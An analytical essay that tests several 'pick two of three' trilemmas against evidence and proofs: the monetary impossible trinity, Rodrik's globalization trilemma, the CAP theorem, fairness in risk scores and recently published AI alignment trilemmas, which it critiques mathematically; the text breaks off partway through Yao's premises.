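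It's also not clear that the sum should be constant, because the trilemma requires a country to give up at least one goal but allows it to give up two. Georgiadis and Zhu (2019), in *Monetary policy spillovers, capital controls and exchange rate flexibility*, studied 47 economies, and about 15% of their monthly observations combine a flexible exchange rate with extensive capital controls, which means giving up both a stable exchange rate and free capital movement.

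Aizenman, Chinn and Ito's work is still useful as a description of what governments do. Georgiadis and Zhu cite it as evidence that many governments choose a middle ground, with partly flexible exchange rates and partly open capital markets. This raises the question of what those governments gain from the compromise.

### Partial pegs and partial controls

In *Rounding the Corners of the Policy Trilemma*, Klein and Shambaugh (2015) studied data on more than 100 economies from 1973 to 2011. They found that moderate exchange-rate flexibility gave countries some monetary autonomy, especially emerging and developing economies. Partial capital controls generally gave no more autonomy than open capital markets, unless the controls were quite extensive.

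The effect of exchange rate flexibility is gradual. In Brookings' *Is there a dilemma with the trilemma*, a summary of this research, countries with soft pegs responded to the base country's interest rate less than countries with tight pegs and more than countries with floating exchange rates. (A soft peg keeps a currency stable but lets it move more than a tight peg does, for example within ±5% over a year.) By contrast, countries with limited capital controls responded about as strongly as countries with none, and only closed capital markets made a clear difference.

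Interest parity alone does not predict this contrast, since a uniform tax on foreign loans works much like an exchange-rate band. But real controls are rarely uniform. They may cover bonds but not bank loans, and investors can then move their money through whatever remains open. This is probably why a government gains so little from restricting only some flows.

A government that wants a little more control over its interest rate should therefore relax its peg before it tries mild capital controls. The two compromises look equally good on a triangle with one goal at each corner, and only measurement could show that relaxing the peg works much better.

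### Can a floating country control its own economy?

Hélène Rey disputes the trilemma's claim that a country open to foreign capital can keep an independent monetary policy by letting its exchange rate float. She and others have documented a global financial cycle, in which financial conditions rise and fall together in much of the world. Rey argues that this cycle also affects countries with floating exchange rates and weakens the effect of the central bank's interest rate on local lending and asset prices. If so, only capital controls protect a country, and governments face a dilemma between free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy, whatever they do about the exchange rate.

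Evangelia Passari and Rey published supporting evidence in 2015. Across 53 economies between 1990 and 2012, they found no significant difference between exchange-rate regimes in how strongly the global cycle affected local financial conditions. In 2016, Rey obtained similar results for Canada, Sweden, New Zealand and Britain, which are among the countries where a floating currency should be most likely to work well. All four had floating currencies and central banks with inflation targets.

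This evidence doesn't contradict the regressions on short-term rates, because those regressions test whether a central bank can set its own rate, not whether the rate has the effect the bank wants. Suppose a central bank raises its rate from 2% to 3% to slow a housing boom. Nobody forces it to go back to 2%, so it is independent in the sense Shambaugh measured. But if foreign investors are eager to lend at the same time, mortgage rates may hardly rise and house prices may keep climbing.

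In his 2015 reply to Rey, Maurice Obstfeld found that countries with flexible exchange rates had more independent short-term interest rates, but that the base country's influence on long-term rates was the same under every exchange-rate regime. Enisse Kharroubi and Fabrizio Zampolli reported in 2016 that this influence on long-term rates was even stronger in countries with very flexible exchange rates. Obstfeld therefore defended the trilemma but conceded part of Rey's argument. The central bank of a country with a floating exchange rate controls the rate for overnight or three-month loans, but many households and companies borrow for ten years or more.

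Obstfeld, Shambaugh and Taylor had raised this problem in 2004. They wrote, in a discussion of narrow exchange-rate bands, that it was still an open question whether control over short-term rates alone gives a central bank much influence over the economy. They also pointed out that a floating exchange rate can help a country even if its interest rate always matches the foreign one. For example, if demand for the country's exports permanently falls, a cheaper currency can make them competitive again without any action by the central bank.

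Whether floating exchange rates protect output and employment is therefore a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed. Julian di Giovanni and Shambaugh found in 2008 that when foreign interest rates rise, output falls less in countries with floating currencies than in those with pegs. But Corsetti, Kuester and colleagues found in *The Exchange Rate Insulation Puzzle* (2020) that shocks from the euro area affected neighbouring countries with floats at least as much as those with pegs.

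Central banks' choice of target may be part of the explanation. Corsetti and colleagues show that a standard economic model predicts large effects under a float if the central bank targets headline inflation, which includes the prices of imported goods. When the currency falls, imports become more expensive and headline inflation rises, so the bank raises its interest rate. This supports the currency and cancels much of the benefit of floating. A bank with a different target could have let the currency fall further. But the model can't explain all of the European evidence at once.

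### Why some floating countries follow the base country anyway

Other researchers have questioned whether countries with floating exchange rates even set their short-term interest rates independently. Boris Hofmann and Előd Takáts studied 30 economies between 2000 and 2014 and found that flexible exchange rates did not weaken the effect of American policy rates on local ones. In *International transmissions of monetary shocks*, Han and Wei (2018) studied 28 economies between 1990 and 2014 and reached the more limited conclusion that flexible exchange rates did not reduce the effect of American rate cuts on local rates. They describe this result in their subtitle as "between a trilemma and a dilemma".

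*Monetary Trilemma Dilemma or Something in Between* reports nearly the opposite asymmetry, with countries tending to follow the base country's rate increases, whatever their exchange-rate regime, but not its cuts. Both patterns are easy to explain. A central bank might follow foreign cuts to keep its currency from rising and hurting exporters, or follow foreign increases to keep capital from leaving and its currency from falling. Because a plausible explanation is available either way, neither deserves much weight until the measurements agree.

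Georgiadis and Zhu tried to isolate the base country's influence using monthly data from January 2002 to December 2018, excluding the financial crisis from July 2007 to December 2009. For each group of countries, they estimated a rule that predicts the central bank's interest rate from its previous rate, the base country's rate, commodity prices, stock-market volatility, and forecasts of local growth and inflation. The local forecasts account for booms that both economies share, so the estimate for the base rate measures only how far the central bank follows that rate beyond what local conditions would justify.

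| Exchange rate | Limited capital controls | Extensive capital controls |
|---|---|---|
| Limited flexibility | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Extensive flexibility | 0.45 | 0.20 |

As the trilemma predicts, sensitivity to the base rate is highest for countries with neither flexibility nor controls and lowest for countries with both. The last estimate, 0.20, is not statistically different from zero. But the differences between the groups are uncertain. Of the four comparisons Georgiadis and Zhu tested, only the one between 0.61 and 0.20 is significant at the 5% level. If the groups did not differ, the predicted order would still come up by chance roughly one time in twelve.

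They then asked why countries with flexible exchange rates follow the base country at all, and proposed foreign-currency debt as a reason. Suppose a company in Colombia owes 100 million dollars. If the peso loses 20% of its value against the dollar, the company's debt in pesos grows by 25%. When many banks and companies are in this position, a falling currency can set off a financial crisis. A central bank may therefore match an American rate increase to support the currency, even though it has no peg to maintain.

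To test this, Georgiadis and Zhu looked at how much each country owned and owed in foreign currencies between 2002 and 2012. A country with a floating exchange rate and an average balance had a sensitivity of 0.40. The sensitivity was about zero if the balance was one standard deviation better. If it was one standard deviation worse, their estimates imply a sensitivity of 0.94, higher than their estimate for countries with pegs and open capital markets.

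The effect came mainly from bonds and bank loans, not from shares or direct investment, where the investor bears part of the loss. This fits the explanation, because a company can go bankrupt over a loan in dollars but not over a fall in its share price. However, the overall effect disappears in the data before July 2007, where only debt in foreign currency still seems to matter. Georgiadis and Zhu also found that countries with floating exchange rates followed base-rate increases but not cuts, though the estimate for cuts is too imprecise to settle the disagreement with Han and Wei.

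A central bank with a trusted peg and open capital markets cannot set its own interest rate. One with a floating currency can, but may choose not to because it worries about dollar debts. The government could make an independent rate easier to choose by discouraging companies from borrowing in dollars. An interest-rate regression cannot distinguish the two banks if both follow the Federal Reserve.

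### What economists kept and what they gave up

Economists weakened the prediction over two decades of tests. Georgiadis and Zhu describe the textbook version as predicting a sensitivity of 1 for countries with a peg and open capital markets, and 0 for the other three combinations. They test a weaker version that predicts only which groups should be more sensitive than others. Nobody had found the textbook values. Sensitivity was usually well below 1 for pegs with open capital markets, and it was well above 0 for floats with open capital markets. The ranking held up much better, in data from both the gold standard and the 2000s.

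At the start of this period, economists disagreed even about whether floating gave countries more monetary independence than pegging. Jeffrey Frankel and colleagues had argued that it gave little independence to any country except Germany and Japan. Shambaugh found eleven other countries without pegs, including Australia, Britain, Ghana and Brazil, whose interest rates had no clear long-run link to the base country's rate and adjusted to it very slowly. He attributed the disagreement partly to Frankel's small sample of floating countries and partly to the fact that some of them had pegs in practice. Several later studies, including Obstfeld's in 2015, again found that countries with floating exchange rates have more control over short-term interest rates.

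Economists have had to revise their claims about the value of floating more heavily. Klein and Shambaugh's work supports the claim that a floating exchange rate lets a central bank set a short-term interest rate different from those abroad. But Rey's results and Obstfeld's findings on long-term rates make it doubtful that setting the short-term rate is enough to control credit and spending at home. Older models treated these two powers as nearly the same, because in them a central bank that could change the money supply could also change income.

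## What happened to other claims that only two of three goals can be had?

Economists had derived the impossible trinity before they tested it, so they knew what to measure. Many other claims of this form start without a derivation. Three well-known claims, about globalization, databases and fairness, have fared very differently.

### Globalization, sovereignty and democracy

In *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?* (2000), Dani Rodrik proposed a political trilemma "by analogy" with the impossible trinity, in which the world can have at most two of complete economic integration, the nation-state and mass politics. Integration is complete when borders no longer hinder trade in goods, services or capital. A nation-state makes and administers its own laws. Mass politics means that everyone can vote, many people are politically active, and institutions respond to them. Later researchers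 usually call the nation-state goal "sovereignty" and the mass politics goal "democracy".

Rodrik's argument starts from the fact that borders hinder trade even without tariffs. For example, a company that sells abroad may find that a foreign court won't enforce its contract. In *Feasible Globalizations* (2002), he cited a calculation that two Canadian provinces traded 20 times as much with each other as a province did with an equally distant American state, although later studies found a smaller difference. Removing these obstacles requires rules that work across borders, and somebody has to make them. Rodrik saw three possibilities:

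- A world government that answers to voters makes the rules, and nation-states lose most of their power. He called this global federalism.
- Each nation-state adopts whatever rules international markets favour, and its voters can no longer choose different ones. Rodrik borrowed the journalist Thomas Friedman's name for this, the Golden Straitjacket.
- Countries keep their own rules and accept incomplete integration, as they did under Bretton Woods, when governments could restrict capital flows and protect their farmers.

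This argument is plausible, but unlike the derivation from interest parity, it has a gap. Voters might freely choose the rules that markets favour, and then a country would achieve all three goals. To rule this out, Rodrik needs the premise that voters will eventually want something else. His evidence is that once workers had gained the vote and organized, governments could no longer follow the policies that the gold standard required.

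Martin Sandbu, in an exchange with Rodrik that Equitable Growth's *Must-read* reproduced, asked whether integration limits a dictatorship as much as it limits a democracy. If it does, the conflict is only between integration and sovereignty, and a country gains nothing by giving up democracy. Palley (2021), in *National Policy Space*, rejected the trilemma framing altogether and proposed studying how globalization changes the range of policies open to a government.

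Aizenman and Ito (2020), in *The Political-Economy Trilemma*, tried to measure the tradeoff in 139 countries between 1975 and 2016. They scored each country from 0 to 1 on each goal. These are the average scores at the beginning and end of the period:

| Countries | Globalization, 1975–81 to 2009–16 | Democracy | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialized | 0.52 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.41 to 0.29 |
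| Emerging markets | 0.20 to 0.52 | 0.46 to 0.68 | 0.65 to 0.46 |
| Other developing countries | 0.16 to 0.48 | 0.24 to 0.56 | 0.70 to 0.51 |

Globalization and democracy rose in all three groups of countries while sovereignty fell, and the gains were much larger than the losses. One would expect this of countries that had not yet reached the limit of how much of the three goals they could have at once.

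Aizenman and Ito nevertheless concluded that developing countries face a trilemma and industrialized countries a dilemma between globalization and sovereignty. They regressed the constant 1 on the three scores, as in the test of the impossible trinity, and the good fit (an adjusted R² of 0.94) is equally weak evidence here. For industrialized countries, the democracy score varied so little that it predicted the constant almost by itself, and the weight on globalization was 0.014, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The dilemma appeared only after they dropped democracy from the regression for these countries, which gave weights of 1.04 for globalization and 0.47 for sovereignty.

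If industrialized countries had traded one goal for the other at those weights, the weighted sum would have stayed close to 1. Using the averages in the table, it rises from about 0.73 to about 1.12. Aizenman and Ito also report that the sum was below 1 until about 2000 and above 1 afterwards. So these countries gained far more globalization than a fixed tradeoff would have allowed.

Funke and Zhong (2020), in *The political globalisation trilemma revisited*, studied 165 countries between 2006 and 2017. In 2017, countries with more economic integration had less sovereignty but more democracy, and countries with more sovereignty had slightly less democracy. In their long-run estimates, on scales from 1 to 10, one extra point of globalization went with 0.18 points less sovereignty, and one extra point of democracy went with 0.13 points less sovereignty. They consider the trilemma confirmed.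 Only one of their three estimation methods found significant long-run effects, but a statistical test favoured that method.

Integration and democracy did not conflict in either study. A Cato Institute brief describes similar results by Stefani Branilović and Tibor Rutar for more than 140 countries. Globalization and democracy were positively correlated between 1980 and 2022, though not between 2011 and 2022. These are only correlations, and they don't refute Rodrik, because countries could have gained both by giving up sovereignty, as many members of the European Union seem to have done.

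The conflict between integration and sovereignty appears in both studies, but they measure sovereignty differently. Aizenman and Ito treat a country as sovereign if one party dominates the government, nationalists run it, and it controls the whole legislature. Funke and Zhong instead look at whether the country has signed few treaties and joined few international organizations. A one-party nationalist state that signs every treaty would score high on the first measure and low on the second. In both studies, some of the conflict between goals also comes from the measures themselves. Funke and Zhong's index of economic globalization counts trade agreements, so signing one can raise a country's globalization score and lower its sovereignty score. In Aizenman and Ito's data, sharing power among several parties lowers the sovereignty score and probably raises the democracy score, which depends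 partly on how hard it is for a leader to change policy alone.

A single country with all three goals would be stronger evidence against the trilemma than any correlation. Funke and Zhong suggest Switzerland, which has direct democracy, guards its sovereignty and has almost unrestricted access to the European Union's market without being a member. But a defender of the trilemma can reply that Switzerland is not completely integrated. Rodrik thought the world was nowhere near complete integration, so no existing country can test his claim in its strict form. Funke and Zhong also looked separately at "hyperglobalised" countries, which they defined as those with above-median trade relative to the size of their economies, but half of all countries meet that definition however little they trade.

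The main lesson is that a trilemma without a derivation leaves its terms open to interpretation. Unlike interest parity, Rodrik's argument makes no numerical prediction, so researchers had to choose their own measures, and their results depended partly on that choice.

Rodrik has since been fairly modest about the claim, calling his original article "speculative" in Project Syndicate's *A New Trilemma Haunts the World Economy* (2024). There he also proposed a new trilemma between fighting climate change, strengthening the middle class in rich countries and reducing global poverty, but only "under current policy trajectories". His book *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World* (2025) explains how to achieve all three. Bibow's *Globalization—Quo Vadis?* (2026) accordingly describes the new conflict as tensions between conventional policies, not as a trilemma. If better policies can remove the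 conflict, achieving all three goals was never impossible.

### Databases that lose contact

Large websites keep copies of their data on many servers, often on different continents. In a lecture in 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that such a system can have at most two of consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Engineers call this the CAP theorem, although Brewer had no proof when he proposed it. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch published one in 2002, and to do so they had to say exactly what the three words meant:

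- Consistency means that the system behaves as if there were only one copy of the data. Once a write has finished, every later read must return the new value or a still newer one.
- Availability means that every request to a working server eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that the system keeps its other promises even if the network loses any number of messages between servers.

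Suppose a server in London and a server in Tokyo both store the number 0, and the connection between them fails. A customer in London changes the number to 1. Availability requires the London server to confirm the change, even though it can't reach Tokyo. Another customer then asks the Tokyo server for the number, and availability requires it to answer too. But the Tokyo server has received exactly the same messages as it would have if nobody had changed the number. In that case the only consistent answer would be 0, so it also answers 0 now, even though consistency requires it to answer 1.

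The proof does not depend on how the servers work, so no program can avoid the contradiction. Gilbert and Lynch also showed that the problem remains when messages are delayed but never lost. If servers have no clocks and a message can take any amount of time, a server can't tell a lost message from a late one. So a server that has to answer even when messages are lost will sometimes answer before a late message arrives.

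Each pair is achievable, though some ways to achieve it are useless, as with Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem. A system that never answers is consistent and tolerates partitions, and one that always answers 0 is available and tolerates them. More usefully, a bank can stop accepting transactions on one side of a broken connection to stay consistent, and a shop can keep showing a product page that is a few minutes old to stay available.

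The remaining pair, consistency and availability without partition tolerance, is an odd choice because engineers can't prevent networks from losing messages. A designer who gives up partition tolerance has only left unspecified what will happen when the connection breaks. Partition tolerance is listed as a goal, but partitions are a circumstance designers have to deal with, so for most systems the choice is between consistency and availability during a partition.

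In a 2012 article, Brewer wrote that the slogan "two of three" had always been misleading, because partitions are rare and a system can usually have both consistency and availability the rest of the time. The same system can also make different choices for different data, such as protecting account balances more strictly than profile pictures. *NoSQL Databases* (2020), a survey of database designs, quotes his remark that all three properties are "more continuous than binary".

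Suppose the connection is down for one hour a year, and the Tokyo server refuses all requests during that hour. The system is then not available in Gilbert and Lynch's sense. The theorem rules out perfect availability, but this system still answers requests 99.99% of the time.

In *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, Kleppmann (2015) found problems in the theorem's definitions. Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability sets no deadline, so a server that answers after a year still counts as available. A server could even wait for the connection to return and then answer correctly, so the contradiction arises only if the break may last forever. A database can also fail to meet the definition and still serve nearly all its customers, if they can reach the side of the network that keeps working. Kleppmann warns that engineers often cite the theorem as proof that databases with weaker consistency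 are more available, which is only partly true.

The theorem also leaves out the everyday delay involved in keeping distant copies consistent. Servers have to wait for each other even when the network works perfectly. If a message from London to Tokyo takes a tenth of a second, strict consistency adds about that much delay to reads and writes. Kleppmann therefore proposed asking how the time each operation takes depends on network delay. A server can answer at once under causal consistency, a weaker standard that requires only that nobody sees an effect before its cause. *NoSQL Databases* describes a rule called PACELC, under which the designer chooses between availability and consistency during a partition, and between speed and consistency the rest of the time.

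Researchers have continued to work out exactly what the theorem rules out. In 2021, Edward Lee and colleagues turned its yes-or-no result into an equation relating inconsistency, unavailability and delay. *Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)* (2025) claims that the kinds of consistency that survive a partition are exactly those that need no arbitration between conflicting operations.

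Brewer's conjecture became a theorem, and nobody has found an error in the proof. But the theorem is narrower than the slogan "two of three", and engineers who applied the slogan to ordinary operation gave up consistency they could have kept. Anyone who hears that a trilemma has been proved should therefore check whether the proof uses the names of the three goals in their everyday sense.

### Fair predictions

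Some American courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined one such score, COMPAS, in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were correct, and researchers soon proved that the two findings were mathematically connected.

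Alexandra Chouldechova's version of the proof uses four quantities for each group:

- The base rate p is the share of people who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of people labelled high-risk among those who do not reoffend.

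In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly labels (1 − FNR) × pN of them as high-risk. For every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The exception is a score that never wrongly labels anyone high-risk. Its PPV is 1, so its false-positive rate is zero in both groups, even if it misses some reoffenders.

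Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.3 in both groups. If the first group has 1,000 people and a base rate of 50%, 500 reoffend and the score correctly labels 350 of them high-risk. It also labels an average of 87.5 of the other 500 high-risk, so the FPR is 17.5%. If the second group has a base rate of 20%, its FPR is 4.4%. Someone who doesn't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second.

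Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for scores that are probabilities. They wanted a score to be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score y in both groups, and everyone else to have the same average score x. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

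p = (1 − p)x + py

This rearranges to p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless x = 0 and y = 1, which means every prediction is correct. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) lists the same two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction.

Both theorems apply to any difference in base rates, however small, but Chouldechova's equation also gives the size of the conflict. If the base rates are 50% and 45% instead of 50% and 20%, the false-positive rates are 17.5% and 14.3%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points instead of 13.1. Lowering the second group's PPV from 0.8 to about 0.77 would close that gap. With base rates of 50% and 20%, its PPV would have to fall to 0.5, so half of its high-risk labels would be wrong. The three goals are incompatible in both cases, so a designer can learn almost nothing from that fact alone about how much they will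 have to give up.

Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, made this point more generally. They showed analytically that if a designer accepts small differences between groups instead of demanding none, a large set of models meets several supposedly incompatible criteria at once. They concluded that fairness on multiple criteria is much more achievable than researchers had believed.

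This fits the original theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are close to equal or predictions are close to perfect. So the relaxation helps most when the groups are already similar or the model is already accurate. With base rates of 50% and 20%, raising the PPV from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the gap in false-positive rates from 13.1 to 2.8 percentage points.

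A large set of fair models is also useful only if some of them predict well. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 45%, and a court labels 30% of each group as high-risk at random. Both groups then have a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 70%, and the PPV is 50% in one group and 45% in the other. The groups differ by at most 5 points on each measure, but the labels don't help predict who is high-risk.

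It also matters whether a designer measures a small gap as a difference or as a ratio. Bell and colleagues' conclusion is reassuring if a gap of 2.8 percentage points is acceptable. But when the PPV and the FNR are the same in both groups, the ratio between the groups' false-positive rates depends only on their base rates. With base rates of 50% and 20%, that ratio is four to one whether the PPV is 0.8 or 0.95. A better model harms fewer innocent people in both groups, but an innocent person in the first group is still four times as likely to be harmed as one in the second.

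*Embracing Contradiction* cites work by Liu and colleagues, who argued that impossibility results often depend on unstated assumptions about how the data were produced. Courts usually know who was arrested again but not who committed another crime. If the police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate can be higher even when the true rates are equal. The algebra still holds for the recorded numbers, but a court that equalizes them may not have treated the two groups alike.

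## Do the published alignment trilemmas prove what they announce?

Three papers from 2025 each describe an "Alignment Trilemma", but their goals differ. Sahoo and colleagues list representativeness, tractability and robustness. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, lists strong optimization, faithful capture of human values and generalization to new situations. Raheja and Pochhi (2025), in *The Alignment Trilemma*, list direct alignment, capability preservation and what they call meta-alignment. The first two papers announce a proof, but Sahoo and colleagues never give theirs, and Gaikwad's is wrong.

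### The RLHF trilemma

Sahoo and colleagues measure two kinds of error. The first, ε, is how far a lab's picture of human values is from the truth. The second, δ, is the share of disturbances, such as attacks or changes in how people use the system, under which the system performs unacceptably. They write in their abstract that they "prove" that getting ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001 for a global population takes at least on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions of the context. The rest of the paper contains three definitions, an "informal" statement of the trilemma and several formulas for the computation required, but it doesn't derive the formulas.

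A lower bound has to hold for every possible method. The 2^d probably comes from counting contexts, since d yes-or-no features can combine in 2^d ways. A method that checks every combination needs 2^d steps, but other methods may not. If each feature lowers a system's score by its own fixed amount, for example, a tester can find the worst combination by checking the features one at a time. A proof would have to show that no such shortcut exists for human values.

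The more detailed version of the bound is

κ × 2^d / (ε² × n × δ)

Sahoo and colleagues don't define κ. The n appears to be the size of the population, because with κ = 1, a million people, d = 50 and the error limits above, the formula gives about 10^16 operations, which is the bottom of the range they quote. But n is in the denominator, so the cost goes down as the population grows. For 8 billion people, the bound is 8,000 times lower than for a million, although their argument is that larger populations are harder to represent. Nor is 10^16 a prohibitive number if an operation is one step of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took more than 10^23. (The top of their range, 10^51, really is out of reach.)

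### How many people would a lab have to ask?

In Sahoo and colleagues' definition, every person assigns a value to a policy, which here means the whole behaviour of a trained model. The policy is ε-representative if the lab's estimate of the average value across the population is within ε of the true average.

Estimating an average is one of the best-understood problems in statistics. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and a lab asks n randomly chosen people about one fixed policy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that their average is off by ε or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, the lab needs

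n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

The size of the population doesn't appear in this formula, so 18,400 people are enough for a country or for the whole world. Sahoo and colleagues say "true global representation" requires 10^7–10^8 samples, but they give no calculation. Elsewhere they give a lower bound that grows in proportion to the population. With 8 billion people, one disturbance, ε = 0.01 and a constant of 1, that bound is 80 trillion samples, or 10,000 per person, even though asking everyone once would give the exact average.

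There are two good reasons to want more than 18,400 people. Training compares many candidate policies and keeps the one with the highest score, which is often one that the panel happened to overrate. To guard against this, the lab needs accurate estimates for all the candidates at once. It may also want an accurate average for each country or culture separately. In both cases, the lab can split the permitted 5% chance of error among all the estimates:

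| What the lab must estimate to within 0.01 | Number of people |
|---|---|
| One average for one policy | 18,400 |
| One average for each of a million policies | 87,500 |
| 200 group averages for one policy | 9 million |
| 1,000 group averages for one policy | 53 million |

Covering more policies requires few extra people, provided the same people can judge them all. This simple method would give a much higher number if it had to cover every possible setting of a large neural network, since there are vastly more than a million. Each extra group needs its own panel, so adding groups requires many more people. Sahoo and colleagues' figure of 10^7–10^8 is therefore about right for a lab that wants 200 to 1,000 separate averages, but their definition requires only one. Even the stricter goal of separate averages is tractable in their sense, since the number of people needed grows only slightly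 faster than the number of groups. If the lab accepts an error of 0.05 instead of 0.01, 200 groups require about 360,000 people.

In practice, the harder problem is that annotators are not a random sample. A hundred million annotators from one country would still not represent the world's population. Annotators in RLHF also compare pairs of answers rather than value a whole policy, so the reward model has to estimate the policy's value from those comparisons.

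The definition also doesn't match the everyday meaning of "representative". If 90% of people value a policy at 0.9 and the other 10% value it at 0.1, the average is 0.82. A lab that estimates 0.82 has an error of zero, however badly the policy treats the minority. Even a policy that everyone hates counts as perfectly representative if the lab estimates its average value correctly.

### Average or worst case?

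Sahoo and colleagues describe robustness as acceptable performance "across worst-case perturbations", but their formula is weaker. It requires only that, under a randomly drawn perturbation, the average person's valuation stays above a minimum with probability at least 1 − δ. A system that fails completely under one perturbation in a million can meet this standard.

Random failures of this kind are fairly easy to test for. If a lab draws 3,000 disturbances at random and the system performs acceptably under all of them, the lab can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Each test needs a panel of judges, but the number of tests doesn't depend on how many disturbances are possible. These tests only check a finished system. Finding one that passes could still be hard, and a proof of the trilemma would have to show that it is.

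Later in the paper, Sahoo and colleagues switch to a true worst case, in which the lab looks for the policy that does best under the most damaging disturbance. Their remark about NP-hardness concerns this second problem, so it doesn't show that the first is hard.

Taken literally, the definitions even allow a system with all three properties. Suppose a chatbot gives the same polite refusal to every message. No message can change its behavior, and the lab can estimate how much the population values it by asking 18,400 people. If the average value is 0.3 and the minimum acceptable value is no higher, the chatbot is representative, robust and tractable. To exclude it, Sahoo and colleagues would have to set the minimum above what a useless system can reach.

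The paper on the trilemma between representativeness, tractability and robustness asserts that any two can be achieved without the third, but it doesn't demonstrate this. For representativeness and tractability without robustness, it proposes collecting feedback from more demographic groups and claims that corrupting about 5% of the annotations would then destroy robustness entirely. It gives no experiment or calculation to support that claim. For representativeness and robustness without tractability, it describes an ideal optimization that nobody could run.

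### What remains of the claim

Sahoo and colleagues concede in their closing pages that their worst-case reasoning may overstate how severe the tradeoff is in particular settings, and that methods other than RLHF may face different tradeoffs. They also have no measurements of where current models stand, so their estimate that today's systems have an ε of about 0.3 is a guess. By their own account, current systems have "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits", so the trilemma would not yet limit them even if it were true. They also worry that developers will use the trilemma to excuse biased systems.

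The tension they describe still seems real. A small group of similar annotators is cheap and agrees more often, which makes the reward model easier to train but leaves out minority views. A large and open pool of annotators includes more views and is also easier for an attacker to join. This makes the RLHF trilemma a reasonable heuristic about current practice. Sahoo and colleagues themselves suggest ways to weaken the conflict, such as asking people only about questions on which the model is uncertain. (They also cite a separate theorem, by Chakraborty and colleagues, about the limits of giving each answer a single reward score.)

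### Does more optimization always widen the gap?

Gaikwad does give a derivation. Each answer a system can give has a proxy reward r and a true value U, both between 0 and 1, and the "Alignment Gap" is the average of r − U over the system's answers. Training with pressure β multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr) and rescales, which makes answers with high proxy rewards more common. (The full model also includes noise in r.) Gaikwad correctly shows that as β rises, the gap grows at a rate equal to the covariance between r and the error r − U. So if the error tends to be larger for answers with higher proxy rewards, a small increase in β widens the gap.

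For small β, Gaikwad derives a bound of the form

gap ≥ starting gap + aβ − cβ² − allowances for noise and new situations

The trilemma has three conditions. Training must work for arbitrarily large β, the gap must never rise above zero at any β, and the gap must stay within a small tolerance in new situations. To show that they conflict, Gaikwad lets β grow without limit and states that the term aβ dominates. But the bound holds only for small β, and for large β the squared term dominates. With a = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the two terms add up to 0.25 at β = 5, 0 at β = 10 and −90 at β = 100. Because r and U both lie between 0 and 1, the gap is always between −1 and 1, so it can't grow forever, and a guarantee that it is above roughly −90 is worthless.

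The theorem has a simple counterexample, so a more careful proof would not help. Suppose a model can give a good answer, with a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 1, or a bad answer, with a true value of 0.5 and a proxy score of 0.3. The proxy is wrong about the bad answer, as the theorem requires. At first the model gives each answer half of the time, so the gap is −0.1. With more pressure it gives the good answer more often, and the gap rises towards 0 without passing it. The gap grows only because the model's answers improve. If the same is true in every situation, and the noise is too small to reverse the ranking, all three conditions hold.

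Gaikwad's argument would also prove more than a trilemma. If strong optimization alone pushed the gap above zero, it would conflict with value capture whether or not the system generalized, and there would be no trilemma. That doesn't fit Gaikwad's own experiments, where Gaikwad credits direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, with both strong optimization and value capture. None of the five methods tested had both value capture and generalization.

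The experiments are still informative as measurements of present methods. Gaikwad trained models at five levels of pressure, on a total budget of under $250, and the gap widened with pressure under every method. It grew by 0.09 per unit of pressure under RLHF but only 0.05 under DPO, and asking annotators for their reasons reduced the growth by 15%.

Showing that no method could do better would require a limit that doesn't depend on the training algorithm. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) seeks such a limit for a fixed reward and a fixed starting model, so that researchers can tell how close current techniques are to the best possible. That limit is narrower than Gaikwad's trilemma because a developer can still improve the reward or start from a better model.

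Gaikwad claims less in the abstract than in the theorems, describing the contribution as "not a definitive impossibility theorem". Eleven days after posting the paper, Gaikwad replaced the abstract with one that doesn't mention the trilemma and announced a "formal impossibility theorem" of a different kind. According to this theorem, when feedback is biased by ε in a fraction α of situations, a learner needs exponentially many samples, exp(nαε²), to discover the true reward. This is doubtful, because in standard results of this type n is the number of samples and the chance of error shrinks like exp(−nαε²), so a small multiple of 1/(αε²) samples is enough. With α = 1% and ε = 0.1, 1/(αε²) is 10,000.

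### A proof that assumes its conclusion

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, makes a much stronger claim, that any neural network capable of useful work must fail catastrophically. A family of networks is a universal approximator if large enough members can come as close as desired to any continuous function. Yao calls a function catastrophic where a tiny change in the input changes the output dramatically. The main proof has three premises:

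1. Almost every smooth function is full of catastrophic points.
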